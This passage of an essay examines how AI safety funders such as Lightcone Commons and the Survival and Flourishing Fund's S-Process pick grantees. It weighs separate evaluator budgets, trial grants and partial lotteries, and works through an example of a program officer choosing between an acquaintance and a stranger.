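Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, lets donors appoint "direct grantors" who can make immediate grants. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and evaluators recommend money for that project in the next round, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. Lightcone also encourages donors to give more to grantors whose choices evaluators later rate highly. A grantor who backs bad projects gradually runs out of money, but so might one who backs good projects that the evaluators don't like. Refilling budgets according to results that outsiders can check would reduce this problem.

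The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone use a method called the S-Process in their main rounds. Each evaluator estimates how valuable the next dollar would be for each project and how quickly that value falls as the project gets more money. A donor makes similar estimates of how much more money each evaluator should direct. An algorithm then distributes money on behalf of each evaluator in turn (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

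Giving each evaluator a separate budget corrects a weakness of averaging their scores. Suppose three evaluators score a strange idea +5, −1 and −1. The average is 1, so the Long-Term Future Fund would have rejected it. If each evaluator instead controls $100,000, the one who scored it +5 can fund it without persuading the others. An evaluator can also fund a friend's poor project, but the damage is limited to that evaluator's budget.

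Separate budgets can also help with conflicts of interest. Two of the six main-group evaluators in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, led MIRI. If they stayed out of decisions about their own organization, that may be one reason the main group proposed so much less for MIRI than the freedom group did. MIRI could still get money from people who did not work there.

The process takes a lot of time. A round lasts six to eight months, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times, described the 2026 round as under heavy strain. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that recommenders faced more than 200 applications and were expected to spend about 30 hours on them. That is about nine minutes per application, before any discussion. Mowshowitz usually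 spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time. With so little time per application, evaluators have a strong reason to rely on what they already know about the applicants familiar to them.

Mowshowitz's overall view was still positive. Another 2026 recommender, in *SFF is very suboptimal*, called the process slow and bad for both applicants and recommenders, but thought the decisions were "moderately good" and probably achieved over half of what a better system could with the same budget. These are insiders' opinions, and nobody seems to have compared the results of S-Process grants with those of an ordinary committee.

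Strangers also usually need a speculation grant from one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculators before the fund will evaluate their applications. Over 95 percent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had one. The application form requests the grant automatically, so applicants need no introduction. Recommenders can occasionally add an applicant who didn't receive one. But if the Speculators mostly give grants to people they know, even a diverse group of recommenders will have fewer strangers to choose from.

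Lightcone dropped this requirement and lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise, though its staff still give every application an initial rating. Habryka chooses the evaluators, except those donors bring themselves. At least four of the first seven he announced, including himself, had already evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund or the Long-Term Future Fund. The platform may therefore gain donors faster than it gains evaluators with new opinions.

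Evaluators at Lightcone receive 2 percent of the money they direct, or $20,000 on $1 million. This pays for careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for impressing donors. Donors can read the evaluators' arguments and watch their debates before deciding whom to follow. Habryka suggests that a donor who brings a trusted evaluator might need two or three hours to decide, while one who trusts nobody yet should allow about ten hours. Choosing projects directly would take about 50 hours.

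### Trial grants and partial lotteries

A small trial grant gives a funder evidence about someone she doesn't know. The Transformative AI Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund's successor, plans to keep an open call for proposals, which can bring in such people. It plans to make most of its grants smaller than $150,000. EA Funds says that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens. The Transformative AI Fund also plans to publish quarterly reports explaining a sample of its choices, which donors can then check.

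Suppose one stranger in ten is excellent, and a full grant costs $150,000. Funding ten strangers would cost $1.5 million and support one excellent researcher on average. The funder could instead give each a $25,000 trial grant, and 80 percent of excellent researchers and 20 percent of the others would pass the trial. She would expect to make 2.6 full grants. Including the trials, she would spend $640,000 to support an average of 0.8 excellent researchers, or $800,000 for each one.

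If the trial couldn't distinguish the two groups, and 20 percent of each passed, her cost would rise to $2.75 million for each excellent researcher. Trials are therefore most useful when a few months of work help predict how the following years will go. They work better for a method that a funder can test on known problems than for a theory that may look hopeless for its first two years. They also exclude people who can't leave a job for three months of pay.

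A partial lottery helps when a funder has good reasons to fund some applicants and reject others but cannot rank those in between. She draws lots among the middle group, so friendship doesn't decide which of them get funded. She can also compare the lottery's winners and losers fairly later, since they differ only by chance.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional research. A panel first checks that each proposal is suitable, and the lottery selects among those that pass. Mengyao Liu and colleagues reported in 2020 that 63 percent of the applicants who answered their survey favored the lottery for these grants, and 25 percent opposed it. The survey is evidence that scientists will accept a lottery, but not that a lottery picks better research. No major AI safety funder appears to use a lottery.

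A lottery would still exclude nearly all strangers if entry depended on the funder's estimates of their ability. In the earlier model of a hard-to-judge field, the bar for a grant is an estimated ability of 1. If the funder instead held a lottery for everyone she estimated at 0.8 or higher, about 14 percent of her acquaintances would qualify, compared with 0.6 percent of equally able strangers, because her estimates of strangers stay close to the average. She would do better to set aside some money for strangers and draw lots among those whose proposals pass a basic check.

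A lottery makes no use of what the funder knows about the applicants. Li's study of NIH reviewers found that such knowledge has some value, so a funder should use a lottery only when she knows little about them.

### One acquaintance and one stranger

Suppose the program officer's foundation has $200,000. Her acquaintance wants $150,000 for his method of supervising AI systems, and the mathematician she has never met wants the same amount to define what it means for a system to have a goal. The foundation could proceed as follows:

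1. **Hand over the decision.** The officer discloses her six-year acquaintance, and a colleague who has met neither applicant takes charge. She becomes a referee and writes down what she has seen her acquaintance do, separately from her opinion of him.
2. **Write the criteria.** Before reading the proposals, the colleague decides what will count as evidence of competence, judgment and honesty. The officer has described the two projects her acquaintance dropped, so the colleague asks the mathematician for a collaborator who has seen him abandon an idea.
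3. **Compare their work blind.** Both applicants spend a paid day looking for the flaw in the same unpublished argument. An assistant removes their names and mixes their answers with three others, and two readers from different circles score all five.
4. **Ask outsiders narrow questions.** A machine learning researcher says whether the supervision method would get a fair test. A mathematician from another field checks the proofs.
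5. **Record forecasts.** The officer, the colleague and the readers each write down what they expect from a three-month trial, without consulting one another.
6. **Run the trial.** If nothing has ruled out either applicant, each gets $25,000 and the same access to advice and introductions. The acquaintance must use his method on problems whose answers the colleague keeps secret. The mathematician must apply his definition to ten systems, including some that earlier definitions got wrong.
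7. **Decide.** The colleague gives the remaining $150,000 to whoever is clearly ahead, or draws lots if neither is.

Suppose the officer forecast an 80 percent chance that her acquaintance's method would recover at least half of the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model. It recovers 30 percent, and he reports this promptly and without excuses. She may have been right about his honesty but too hopeful about his research. The mathematician's definition works for eight of the ten systems and his proofs are correct, but the readers disagree about whether the definition matters. The colleague sees no clear winner and draws lots.

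If the method had recovered 70 percent of the gap and the definition had failed on most of the systems, the colleague would have funded the acquaintance. The acquaintance would then have won the funding on evidence that the mathematician also had a chance to provide.

A year later, the colleague finds out what both men have done, including the one who lost. The foundation records the results. It needs at least 20 forecasts with known results before it can say much about how well the officer judges people she knows.

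If the colleague spends ten hours on each applicant, the readers and referees spend another 20 between them, and everyone's time is worth $100 an hour, the checking costs $4,000, or 2 percent of the $200,000. For a single grant of $20,000, the same checking would take a fifth of the money, and the foundation would do better to treat the whole grant as a trial.
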